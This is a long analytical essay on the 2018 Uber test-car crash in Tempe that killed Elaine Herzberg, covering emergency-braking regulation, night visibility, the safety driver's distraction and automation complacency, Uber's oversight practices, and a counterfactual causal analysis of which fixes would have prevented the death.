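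The standard requires cars to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight. According to the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must brake automatically for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph, the speed limit where Herzberg died. For a vehicle ahead, it must brake at up to 90 mph and avoid contact at up to 62 mph. Because a car can brake and still hit someone, the standard also includes track tests in which the car must stop short of a mannequin at increasing speeds. In the dark tests, essentially all the light comes from the car's own headlights, the condition in which IIHS had found no benefit on real roads.

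The deadline for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029, but it may change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The group argues that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The group's main example is the 62 mph requirement for vehicles ahead, not the pedestrian tests. The court has put the case on hold while the government reviews the rule.

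On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to extend the deadline by two years, to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days, so the 2029 date still stands. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's announcement, cites preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA does not give the number of cars or their scores, and it uses the results to support a delay that the industry wanted. However, the results fit the earlier evidence. Carmakers have been working on night-time performance since IIHS began to emphasise it in its ratings, but some current cars still have difficulty in low light.

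Safety groups object to the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called it unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles. The objection has some merit, because automated cars also have to brake for people in the dark. But the same technology is not necessarily available to ordinary cars. Many automated test cars carry lidar, while the systems in ordinary cars mostly use cameras and radar, partly because of cost.

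NHTSA has also asked for data on false alarms, the problem that led Uber to suppress emergency braking. Poor light makes this problem worse because, with weaker evidence that someone is there, a carmaker has to accept more false alarms to detect the same number of pedestrians.

### How dark was it in Tempe?

Tempe police found that five of the six street lamps within about 600 feet of the crash site were working. The two nearest lamps were 47 and 57 feet south of the point of impact. The car came from the south, so these lamps lit the side of Herzberg that faced it. The broken lamp was 158 feet north, beyond her, and probably made little difference to how visible she was from the car.

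Herzberg was hard to see in other ways. She wore a dark coat and blue jeans, though her shoes were white. Her bicycle had forward- and backward-facing reflectors on its stem and pedals, but she was pushing it across the road, so they did not face the approaching car. The wheels had no side reflectors. A small headlight seems to have been on, but it too pointed across the road.

Many people formed their impression of the crash from dashcam video that Tempe police released a few days later. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car is roughly 125 feet away. Her shoes appear first, then the rims of her bicycle's wheels. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have had about half a second left to brake, so anyone judging by the video could reasonably conclude that the crash was unavoidable.

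The video made the street look darker than it was, which the NTSB attributes to the night-time conditions and to the camera's resolution and lens quality. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour in the following days and could see considerably more than the recording showed.

Four nights after the crash, police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian at the site. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at several points along Herzberg's likely path. Another officer drove the Uber car towards her at 5 mph and reported seeing her from 637 feet, when she was at the edge of the left-turn lane. At 45 mph, a car takes nearly ten seconds to cover that distance.

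This result overstates how far away a driver at normal speed would notice a pedestrian. The officer knew to look for someone, and at 5 mph she had plenty of time to look. The test also did not reproduce the positions of the car and Herzberg during the actual approach. Herzberg, at her walking pace, would have stepped off the median only about seven seconds before impact, so nobody could have seen her in the road for the full ten seconds. But even if an unprepared driver could have noticed her from only half the distance, the driver would have had almost five seconds before impact.

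Darkness did not obviously impair the radar and lidar, which supplied the software's labels. Judging by its speed, the car was about 325 feet (99 metres) away when the lidar first detected Herzberg. That is close to the lidar's stated maximum range, so neither the night nor her dark coat appears to have delayed that detection by much.

Darkness may have mattered more for the cameras. One of the forward camera's main jobs was to help classify objects, but in its recording, as in the dashcam video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. In daylight it would presumably have shown a woman beside a bicycle clearly from the start, which might have led the software to label her a pedestrian early enough to predict her path. This is the strongest argument that darkness helped cause the software's error.

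It is hard to say more than "might", however. The camera's data may have contained detail that a person watching the recording cannot make out. Even once she was visible in the recording, the software switched from "bicycle" to "other" and back again, so a usable picture was not enough for it to classify her consistently. Uber's claim that its later software would have identified her also counts against darkness as the main explanation. Uber based this claim on a simulated reconstruction of the scene, in which the September 2018 version classified her correctly from 88 metres. If the reconstruction accurately reproduced the sensor data from that night, the car had enough information in the dark and the old software made poor use of it.

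Volvo's simulation of its own emergency braking is less useful for judging the effect of darkness, because it assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The IIHS results for lit roads are some evidence that the system could have worked there after dark, but a one-third reduction in crashes is far from a guarantee that it would have.

Uber kept its cars off the road in heavy rain and snow but chose not to restrict driving at night, so both the software and the safety driver had to work in the dark. Darkness may have made the software's task somewhat harder, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the safety driver failed to act. The NTSB found that the street lamps lit Herzberg's path well enough for the driver to follow her movements, and that nothing blocked the driver's view during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

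## Why did the safety driver not intervene?

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had a clear view of a lit road, but she was looking down for nearly the whole time Herzberg was crossing it. She was 44, had worked for Uber since June 2017, and had completed this test route 73 times with the software driving. A camera facing into the car filmed her throughout the trip, so her behaviour is about as well documented as the software's.

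### Where she was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. NTSB investigators found from the video that Vasquez spent 34% of the moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers a third of a mile. It came on her first lap of the route, on the same part of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

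In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. She was still checking the road, but with gaps long enough for somebody to walk across a lane or more. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact, slightly before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds, so she looked up about one second before impact. The Tempe police put it at only half a second, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). Either figure is too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react.

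A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet, and soon switched the software back on. But when the car approached Herzberg, it gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, so Vasquez would have had to notice the danger herself.

### Watching, listening or working

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she was using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log shows that after she switched the software back on, she entered nothing for the rest of the trip, and the tablet displayed nothing that needed an answer.

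Police obtained the safety driver's records from the streaming service Hulu. According to Claims Journal (2018), she had streamed the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes that night, ending at 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. Video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack in Uber's garage, about 15 minutes before setting off, and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

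Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), dispute this in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors who had charged her with negligent homicide. They say she was only listening to the programme over the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed. In their account, the phone by her right knee was her work phone, in a black case, which she was using to follow messages from Uber's base on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Her personal phone, in a gold case, lay on the passenger seat and was the only one with Hulu installed. They also attack the testimony of a police detective, who told the grand jury that she had looked towards her knee at least 166 times and sometimes smiled or laughed.

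The streaming records show that the programme was playing but not whether anyone was watching it, so they can't settle this. The colour of the phone case is better evidence because anyone with the footage can check it. But the lawyers' account does not match what Vasquez told the NTSB, which was that the company phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the tablet. A defence motion described by Phoenix New Times claimed that she was not looking at her phone just before the crash. That claim is consistent with the letter only if "her phone" means the personal one.

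In either version, she was looking at something other than the road for about five seconds. The difference matters more for Uber, because if the company expected a person alone in a moving test car to read messages, it had given her a reason to look down. The NTSB's list of a safety driver's main tasks does not include reading messages. An Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that safety drivers could carry phones for emergencies but that the company had zero tolerance for using digital devices while the car was moving. Uber's daily practice may have differed from its policy, but the letter alone doesn't establish that.

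### What Uber asked of its safety drivers

Uber's training was more serious than some early coverage implied. Besides practicing on a closed course with dummy jaywalkers, trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then spend a final week driving with a mentor. Uber required drivers to keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls, which it said was meant to keep them alert as well as ready to take over, but footage of the crash shows Vasquez with her hands in her lap.

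Fortune (2018) reported that Robbie Miller, then a manager at Uber, had warned executives five days before the crash that several backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained. That may have been true of others, but the NTSB found that Vasquez knew the system well and ruled out her training as a factor.

The job was tedious. Two former safety drivers, Ryan Kelley from Pittsburgh and a man who had worked in Tempe, told CityLab that they repeated the same loops for eight to ten hours a shift, with one scheduled half-hour break. The Tempe driver said he could go an hour or two without having to take the wheel. "You think, maybe I could take my eyes off the road," he said, because the car would react if anything happened. Uber had dismissed both men, one for using his phone and the other for rolling through a stop sign, which he denied doing. They therefore had some reason to criticise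 the company, but both said that Vasquez bore much of the blame.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people had done this job. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside them with a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and combined the two roles. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had started training as a note-taker, and from 25 October she trained to work alone.

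The company also argued that safety had never been part of the second person's job, and that it could fill in the notes later from the car's logs. But a person can improve safety without having a formal safety role. Kelley said that his partners kept him stimulated and watched the pavement for people about to step out. The NTSB regarded the second person as an extra pair of eyes and as a reminder to the driver to do the job properly. A driver would also find it harder to watch a phone for a third of the journey with a colleague in the next seat.

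Drivers working alone had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB says that they were supposed to log an event as soon as they safely could, and that while the car was moving the tablet accepted only entries that took one or two touches. A press article in the AI Incident Database describes a stricter rule that required solo drivers to stop the car before touching the screen, though Kelley admitted that the urge to touch it while moving was sometimes hard to resist. Uber may have changed the rule or applied it differently in different cities.

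Like Uber, Waymo had gone from two safety drivers to one, while Toyota, Nissan and Ford's partner Argo AI kept two, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*. With only one driver in the Waymo car, nobody was supervising it once that driver fell asleep.

Uber's cars filmed the drivers, so the company could have checked how well this arrangement was working. In Tempe it had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. Supervisors said they rarely watched the footage, and Uber told the NTSB that they usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Nobody had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

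The footage that supervisors did watch should have worried them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used it to identify 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule. The company's policy was to dismiss people for using a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. Supervisors mostly watched footage after a complaint, so 18 is a minimum and gives little idea of how common phone use was. They could have estimated this with little effort by reviewing a random sample of the footage.

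### Why attention fades when little goes wrong

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when the British military wanted to know why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key. Most of the decline in their performance came early, and they missed noticeably more signals after the first half hour. This loss of attention over a session is called the vigilance decrement.

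Lisanne Bainbridge applied the finding to industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the automation for errors, which people do badly. The operator also gets less practice running the process by hand, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the work is hardest.

Automation complacency is a different effect, though it can look the same on video. A person who has seen a system work hundreds of times learns to expect it to work again, and so checks it less. This can happen in the first minute of a shift if the expectation carries over from earlier shifts. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure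 it, and that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention.

Complacency fits Vasquez's behaviour better than the vigilance decrement does. She had put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, and her 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. She had been on duty and driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue. A gradual loss of attention that evening can't explain a decision she seems to have made before the drive began. Her 73 earlier trips are a more likely explanation because they had given her good reason to expect that nothing would happen.

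Complacency also grows as the software improves. In one week in March 2017, Uber's test cars on one Tempe loop averaged only 0.67 miles between human interventions, according to internal figures cited by CityLab. A driver who spent a third of that drive looking at a phone would soon have missed a needed intervention. Later, when the former Tempe driver went an hour or two without touching the wheel, the supervisor had much less reason to watch. J. Christian Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, told CityLab that an early form of adaptive cruise control was in some ways safer because it couldn't detect stationary cars, so drivers had to stay alert for every queue of traffic.

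Better software doesn't automatically make a test programme safer, because the safety driver may pay less attention as the car improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of them, so one error goes uncorrected. If engineers then cut the errors to 10, but the driver relaxes and misses 10%, one error still goes uncorrected.

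*Death By Uber 3*, human-factors writer Marc Green's critique of the police investigation, summarises several simulator studies that give some idea of how large the effect might be. Merat and Jamson (2009) compared people driving a simulated car with people supervising an automated one. When another vehicle approached from the left, about three seconds before entering their lane, the drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds and the supervisors in about 2.4. At 45 mph, a car travels about 100 feet in the extra 1.5 seconds. The delay appeared even though the session lasted only 40 minutes.

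Fu and colleagues (2020) studied a situation closer to the one in Tempe. Their participants supervised a simulated car that had to judge whether pedestrians walking beside the road would cross in front of it. When the car occasionally missed one, the supervisors stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided collisions. But when it missed one after catching all the earlier ones, most of the supervised cars hit the pedestrian. According to Green, the reliable trials came second, so tiredness may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

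These studies offer only limited evidence for such a broad claim. Participants know they are being watched, which probably makes them more attentive than a worker alone at night, but they also know that a simulator crash can't kill anyone, which may make them less attentive. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, but response times depend heavily on the situation, so those measured in the studies shouldn't be applied to the Mill Avenue crash.

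### If the lapse was predictable, was it a design failure?

Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the driver's inattention was predictable, because people reliably lose attention when they watch a machine that seldom fails. Uber knew this or should have known it, and had years and plenty of money to design a test programme around it. Instead, it removed the second person from the car. Uber had many months to prevent the death, compared with Vasquez's few seconds. On this argument, anyone who did her job for long enough would have started to look away, so the cause was the job and its shift pattern, and replacing her would have changed little.

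Green therefore thinks it is a mistake to argue about Hulu and Slack. In his view, Vasquez felt comfortable looking away from the road at all because she had experienced so many uneventful trips. The NTSB accepts much of this. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk nor developed effective countermeasures.

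The obvious reply is that Vasquez set up a phone before the drive, knowing that Uber had forbidden phones. That was a choice, whereas Mackworth's volunteers lost concentration involuntarily and missed signals they were trying to see. The former Tempe driver, who had lost his own job over a phone, told CityLab that monitoring the car was "her one job".

This reply is right about what Vasquez could have done, but it doesn't show that Uber's design was adequate. Large and colleagues (2017), cited by Green, found that people supervising automation spend more time on other activities as their trust grows. Phone use is therefore predictable, even if each person who does it makes a choice. Uber also had direct evidence that the ban was failing, because 18 people had broken it. Knowing that some staff ignored the ban, Uber couldn't reasonably rely on it as a safeguard, especially since it seldom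 checked whether they complied.

A better objection to Green is that other safety drivers did sometimes intervene in dangerous situations. They routinely encountered jaywalkers, and in one earlier incident a safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had crossed into the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. Green is therefore too quick to say that nobody could have done the job.

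But these cases don't tell us how often supervision failed. The car logs interventions, but when a driver looks at a phone during a quiet minute, the only record is video that no one watches. Safety drivers probably didn't have to protect a pedestrian from a software error on most of the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, so most of those trips did little to test their supervision. We could compare Vasquez with her colleagues only if we knew how much time they spent looking away on the same route. Uber had recordings that could have shown this, but the NTSB analyzed gaze only for her trip.

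Crash rates are also weak evidence about whether safety drivers were paying attention. In an interview quoted by Streetsblog SF's *BRAKE TIME* (2019), Miller said that the industry's test cars crashed more often than a normal driver would in the same places. If he is right, a computer with a human supervisor did worse than a human alone. But in most of the crashes that Uber recorded before Tempe, another vehicle struck the test car.

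Uber trained its safety drivers to watch the road constantly and to act without waiting for an alert. This also weakens Green's argument that the software was at fault for not alerting the driver in good time. He treats the car as a Level 3 system, which should give such alerts, and an Uber executive had described the test cars as closer to Level 3. Vasquez may have come to rely on alerts, perhaps encouraged by the episode 19 minutes earlier, but nobody had told her that she could.

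Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, argues that people are morally to blame only if they understand their situation, are able to intervene, and control their decision. Organisations can put people where these conditions are hard to meet and then let them absorb the blame for the whole system, a role known as a "moral crumple zone". Uber's staffing and oversight fit that description fairly well. But Devitt also says that being uninformed does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed, and Vasquez wasn't looking, so she didn't know that Herzberg was there.

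The design argument is a sound criticism of Uber even if Vasquez had a choice. A test programme with hundreds of safety drivers has to work even with drivers who sometimes look at a phone, because its managers can't identify them in advance. Uber's programme depended on every driver following the rule on every trip.

### What keeps a safety driver watching

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, its most direct reversal of an earlier decision. The person behind the wheel only watched the road and took over when necessary, while the one beside them took notes and acted as a second monitor. Uber gave both more training, including in how to communicate with each other. Gerdes told CityLab that he always had a second person in the car, even though he tested only on closed tracks.

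There is little data on how much a second person helps. The NTSB's totals for phone violations at Uber cover a period with both two-person and one-person crews, and don't separate the two. Two people watching a reliable car may also both become complacent. The case for a second person rests mainly on accounts from people who have done the job and on the reasonable assumption that a colleague discourages obvious rule-breaking.

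Uber also installed a new camera system that tracks whether the driver is looking at the road. If the driver looks away for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. With the old cameras, no one would notice a problem unless they chose to watch the recording. If Uber had used such a system in March 2018, set to respond after three seconds, it would have sounded at least seven times in the last three minutes of Vasquez's trip, and the 26.5-second look away from the road would have triggered a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who read it promptly could have called her back to the garage.

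But keeping people's eyes on the road doesn't guarantee that they will act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet when the car failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 of them (28%) hit it while looking straight at it. They seem to have expected the car to handle it. Still, nearly three-quarters did avoid the obstacle, a much better result than could be expected from people looking at a phone.

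The case for shorter shifts is weaker, at least as a response to this crash. Uber had allowed up to 10 hours of driving in a shift, with a compulsory break after at most 4.5 hours. It cut this to four hours in the driver's seat, with a break after two. That should help with tiredness, but Vasquez was less than an hour into her drive. In a simulator study by Missy Cummings that Green cites, the average person on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after about 20 minutes, and some did after eight, so no practical shift is short enough to prevent this.

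The experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests another approach, which is to give the supervisor something to detect. Airport security services already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage, so that screeners see apparent threats more often than real ones occur. Testers can't make a car ignore pedestrians on a public road, but they could ask the safety driver to respond to harmless signals near the edge of the driver's view, and record how many the driver missed. This would at least measure attention directly, though the signals could distract the driver.

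The NTSB judged that the second person and the gaze monitoring only began to address the failures in Uber's oversight. Uber's lower speed limit may have helped as much as either. It doesn't make supervisors more attentive, but if one takes 2.4 seconds to respond, the car travels less than 90 feet at 25 mph, compared with about 160 feet at 45 mph.

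## Which changes would have prevented the Tempe death?

We can test whether a failure was a but-for cause by asking whether the car would still have hit Herzberg if only that failure had been corrected. Uber ran this test on its driving software and Volvo ran it on its emergency braking, so both companies were judging their own products. The NTSB worked out what an attentive safety driver could have done.

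Stopping distances give a rough check on all three. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 mph) for most of the approach. Under Uber's March 2018 limits, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s². In that time the car would have covered 26 metres and slowed to 15 m/s. It would then have needed another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42.

A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the car's full 0.92 g needs about 52 metres to stop, including 30 metres travelled before braking begins. According to the NTSB, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If either the software or a driver had begun to respond then, the car would have stopped with more than 20 metres to spare.

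This is a simple calculation rather than a reconstruction of the crash, and it assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that the car keeps a constant speed until braking begins. It also sets a stricter standard than necessary, because the car only had to arrive late enough for Herzberg to get out of its way. The damage to the front of the car was slightly to the passenger side, so she was probably already past the middle. At her walking pace, she would have gone almost 3 feet further in another half second.

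### If the software had predicted her path

By September 2018, Uber had changed its path-prediction software so that it could treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as intending to cross the road, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber reported that when it reran the Tempe crash with this version, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking within half a second, which prevented the collision.

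The NTSB's reports differ on what Uber fed into the software, which affects how realistic the test was. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber used the sensor data from the crash, while the final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. Recorded data would contain whatever had confused the old software, but a rebuilt scene might leave some of that out. Uber's engineers also knew by then which crash the software had to avoid. Software that braked for every object near the road would have passed this test too, and the NTSB does not say how the new version would have behaved on the rest of the drive.

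The September version included other changes, among them the new emergency braking rules, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction. Four seconds before impact, however, the car was about 76 metres away and could have stopped in 42 metres under the old limits. With that much room, suppression would never have begun, so better prediction would have been enough without any change to the braking rules.

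A much later prediction could also have saved Herzberg. When the software relabelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still nearly 50 metres away. The car could have stopped if the software had predicted then that the "bicycle" was crossing the road. Predicting her path by about two seconds before impact would have been enough, even if the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

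### If Volvo's emergency braking had been on

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors worked perfectly, and nobody in the car reacted. At 50 metres, Volvo's system identified that she was on a collision path. It would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before.

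In 17 of the 20 variations, the car missed the pedestrian because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. All 20 are variations of one crash under favourable assumptions, so 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often the system works. The IIHS study found that pedestrian braking cut crashes on real roads by about a third in good light.

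The simulation also appears to have been optimistic. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From about 43 mph, the car would still have hit her at 13 to 15 mph, which is faster than in Volvo's three worst cases. The car was also travelling at the top of the system's speed range for pedestrians, and would have been going faster if it had not been about to turn right.

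Physical tests provide some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. At speeds up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult dummy crossing its path.

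Herzberg would probably have survived an impact at 15 mph. Brian Tefft's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated the average risk of death at 10% for an impact at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. Volvo's system could therefore have saved her either by avoiding the crash or by slowing the car enough to make it survivable.

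The warning might also have helped. If Vasquez had looked up at the sound and braked fully 1.5 seconds later, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 13 mph, even without automatic braking. If she had needed 2.4 seconds, like the supervisors in Merat and Jamson's simulator, she would have braked too late to make much difference.

### If the safety driver had been watching

The NTSB allowed that an attentive driver might have noticed Herzberg later than the radar did, because the car was still leaving a bend when the radar detected her, and drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane. The investigators therefore also considered the moment 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight and Herzberg had just entered the next lane.

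The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. The distances suggest a limit of 2.6 seconds. The car had 74 metres and needed 22 to stop, which left 52 metres to travel at full speed before braking. The NTSB's figure is close to what you get by subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds remaining. That subtraction makes the limit too short, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time.

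A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to respond would have been too late by the NTSB's limit but, going by the distances, would have stopped about 4 metres short of Herzberg. Even a shorter glance away from the road could have left Vasquez enough room. If she had last looked down for three seconds instead of five, she would have looked up with 56 metres left, just enough for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds to stop.

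These calculations assume that a driver who looks at the road sees the pedestrian, understands the danger, and doesn't wait for the car to handle it. In the track experiment by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of the participants hit an obstacle they were looking at, so the NTSB was right to say only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time.

### If the car had braked hard in the last 1.2 seconds

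When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The first row below is from the car's records, and the other rows are calculated from that speed and distance.

| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened: braking suppressed for one second, then an alert | 39 mph |
| No suppression, but still no hard braking unless it would prevent the collision | Little below 39 mph |
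| Immediate braking within the March 2018 limits | About 35 mph |
| The same, with the jerk limit Uber adopted later | About 24 mph |
| Full braking at 0.92 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds | About 15 mph |
| Full braking at 0.92 g with no delay | Stops about 1 metre short |

The last row is physically unrealistic because brakes need time to build up pressure. In the row above it, a delay of a fifth of a second turns a near miss into a collision at 15 mph.

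Removing the one-second suppression would have achieved almost nothing by itself, although many accounts treat it as the fatal design choice. The software would have gone straight to its gentle slowdown, because it could not prevent the collision within its limits. If Uber had also let it brake hard just to soften an impact, the old jerk limit would still have kept the impact speed at about 35 mph. The impact speed would have fallen far enough to greatly improve Herzberg's chances of survival only if Uber had raised the jerk limit as well.

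Uber changed all three rules after the crash. Together, these changes might have saved the pedestrian's life, but the other corrections would more likely have saved her because they would probably have prevented the collision.

### Several causes, each necessary

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a method he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl for stating such claims exactly. An analyst chooses variables to represent the situation and writes an equation for each variable that depends on others. To test a change, the analyst sets one variable to a new value and recalculates the variables that depend on it.

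A simple model of Tempe needs four variables. Let P be 1 if the software fails to predict Herzberg's path in time, V be 1 if Volvo's braking is off, H be 1 if the safety driver isn't watching, and D be 1 if Herzberg dies. Then:

D = min(P, V, H)

D is 1 when all three failures are present and 0 otherwise, so each failure is a but-for cause of the death. The model represents the results above as certain, although they are only likely. It also holds other facts fixed, including Uber's braking rules and Herzberg's decision to cross.

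The but-for test fails when more than one event would have been enough to cause the outcome. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. Removing only one would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

Halpern and Pearl's definition solves this by letting the analyst change other variables first. A factor is a cause if it and the outcome both occurred and the outcome depends on it in some contingency. In the forest, the fire depends on the match if we suppose there was no lightning. A further condition limits which contingencies count, so that the analyst cannot invent a causal link. The definition also excludes irrelevant details, such as the arsonist sneezing as he dropped the match.

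Each of Uber's three braking rules counts as a cause of the impact at more than 30 mph only under this wider definition. Changing one or two of the rules would still have left the car above that speed, so none of them passes the but-for test. But if Uber had already changed any two, changing the third would have prevented an impact above that speed.

Chockler and Halpern (2004) quantify this difference in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote for the winner is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

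By this measure, each of Uber's braking rules has a degree of 1/3 for the high-speed impact. The software's failure to predict the path, the disabled Volvo system and the inattentive driver each have a degree of 1 for the death, because nothing else has to change first. These three degrees can add up to 3 because degree of responsibility, as Halpern notes, "does not act like probability at all". It also doesn't measure moral responsibility, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

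The result also depends on which facts the analyst holds fixed, and the two explanations of Tempe use the same equation but fix different facts. People who blame perception tend to assume that the human might not be watching, as they would for a finished driverless car. That fixes H at 1, so the software's failure stands out. People who blame supervision assume that a prototype makes mistakes, which fixes P at 1 and leaves the safeguards as the causes.

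### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Assigning one percentage of the death to the software and another to the driver raises a problem that epidemiologists also face with diseases that have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses a model of sufficient causes and component causes. A sufficient cause is a complete set of conditions that produces the outcome, and each condition in it is a component cause. Removing any component prevents the cases that this set would have produced.

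In *On the evolution of concepts*, Pearce and Greenland (2022) imagine a group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease. Of these, 21 require both smoking and asbestos exposure, 9 come from smoking without asbestos, and 4 come from asbestos without smoking. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%). The two percentages add up to 157% because the 21 joint cases count towards both.

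In the Tempe model, every component is necessary for the harm, so either correcting the prediction or having an attentive driver would prevent 100% of it. Likewise, if human error contributed to 90% of crashes, better technology could prevent far more than the remaining 10%, because it could catch some of the human errors.

A component's apparent importance also depends on how common the other components are. Software errors would look like a major cause if safety drivers were inattentive, but a minor one if every driver watched the road closely, because the errors would then rarely hurt anyone.

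### How the risks combine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software fails to handle 1 in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and that the safety driver fails to correct 1 in 100 of its errors. If the two failures are independent, the car hits someone in 1 of 1,000,000 encounters. If the driver instead misses 1 error in 3, the car hits someone in 1 of 30,000 encounters, about 33 times as often, even though the software is the same.

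Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, but she could have missed a larger or smaller share of errors, because a driver may have time to recover after a brief glance away and may fail to act even while watching the road.

The software and the driver are unlikely to fail independently, because some situations are hard for both, such as a person in dark clothes stepping out from behind a van. A driver might miss only 1 pedestrian in 100 overall but 1 in 10 of those the software also misses. If the software misses 1 in 10,000, both would miss 1 in 100,000, ten times what the driver's overall record suggests. To estimate this risk, a company needs to know how often its drivers fail when the software has failed, and ordinary trips provide few examples.

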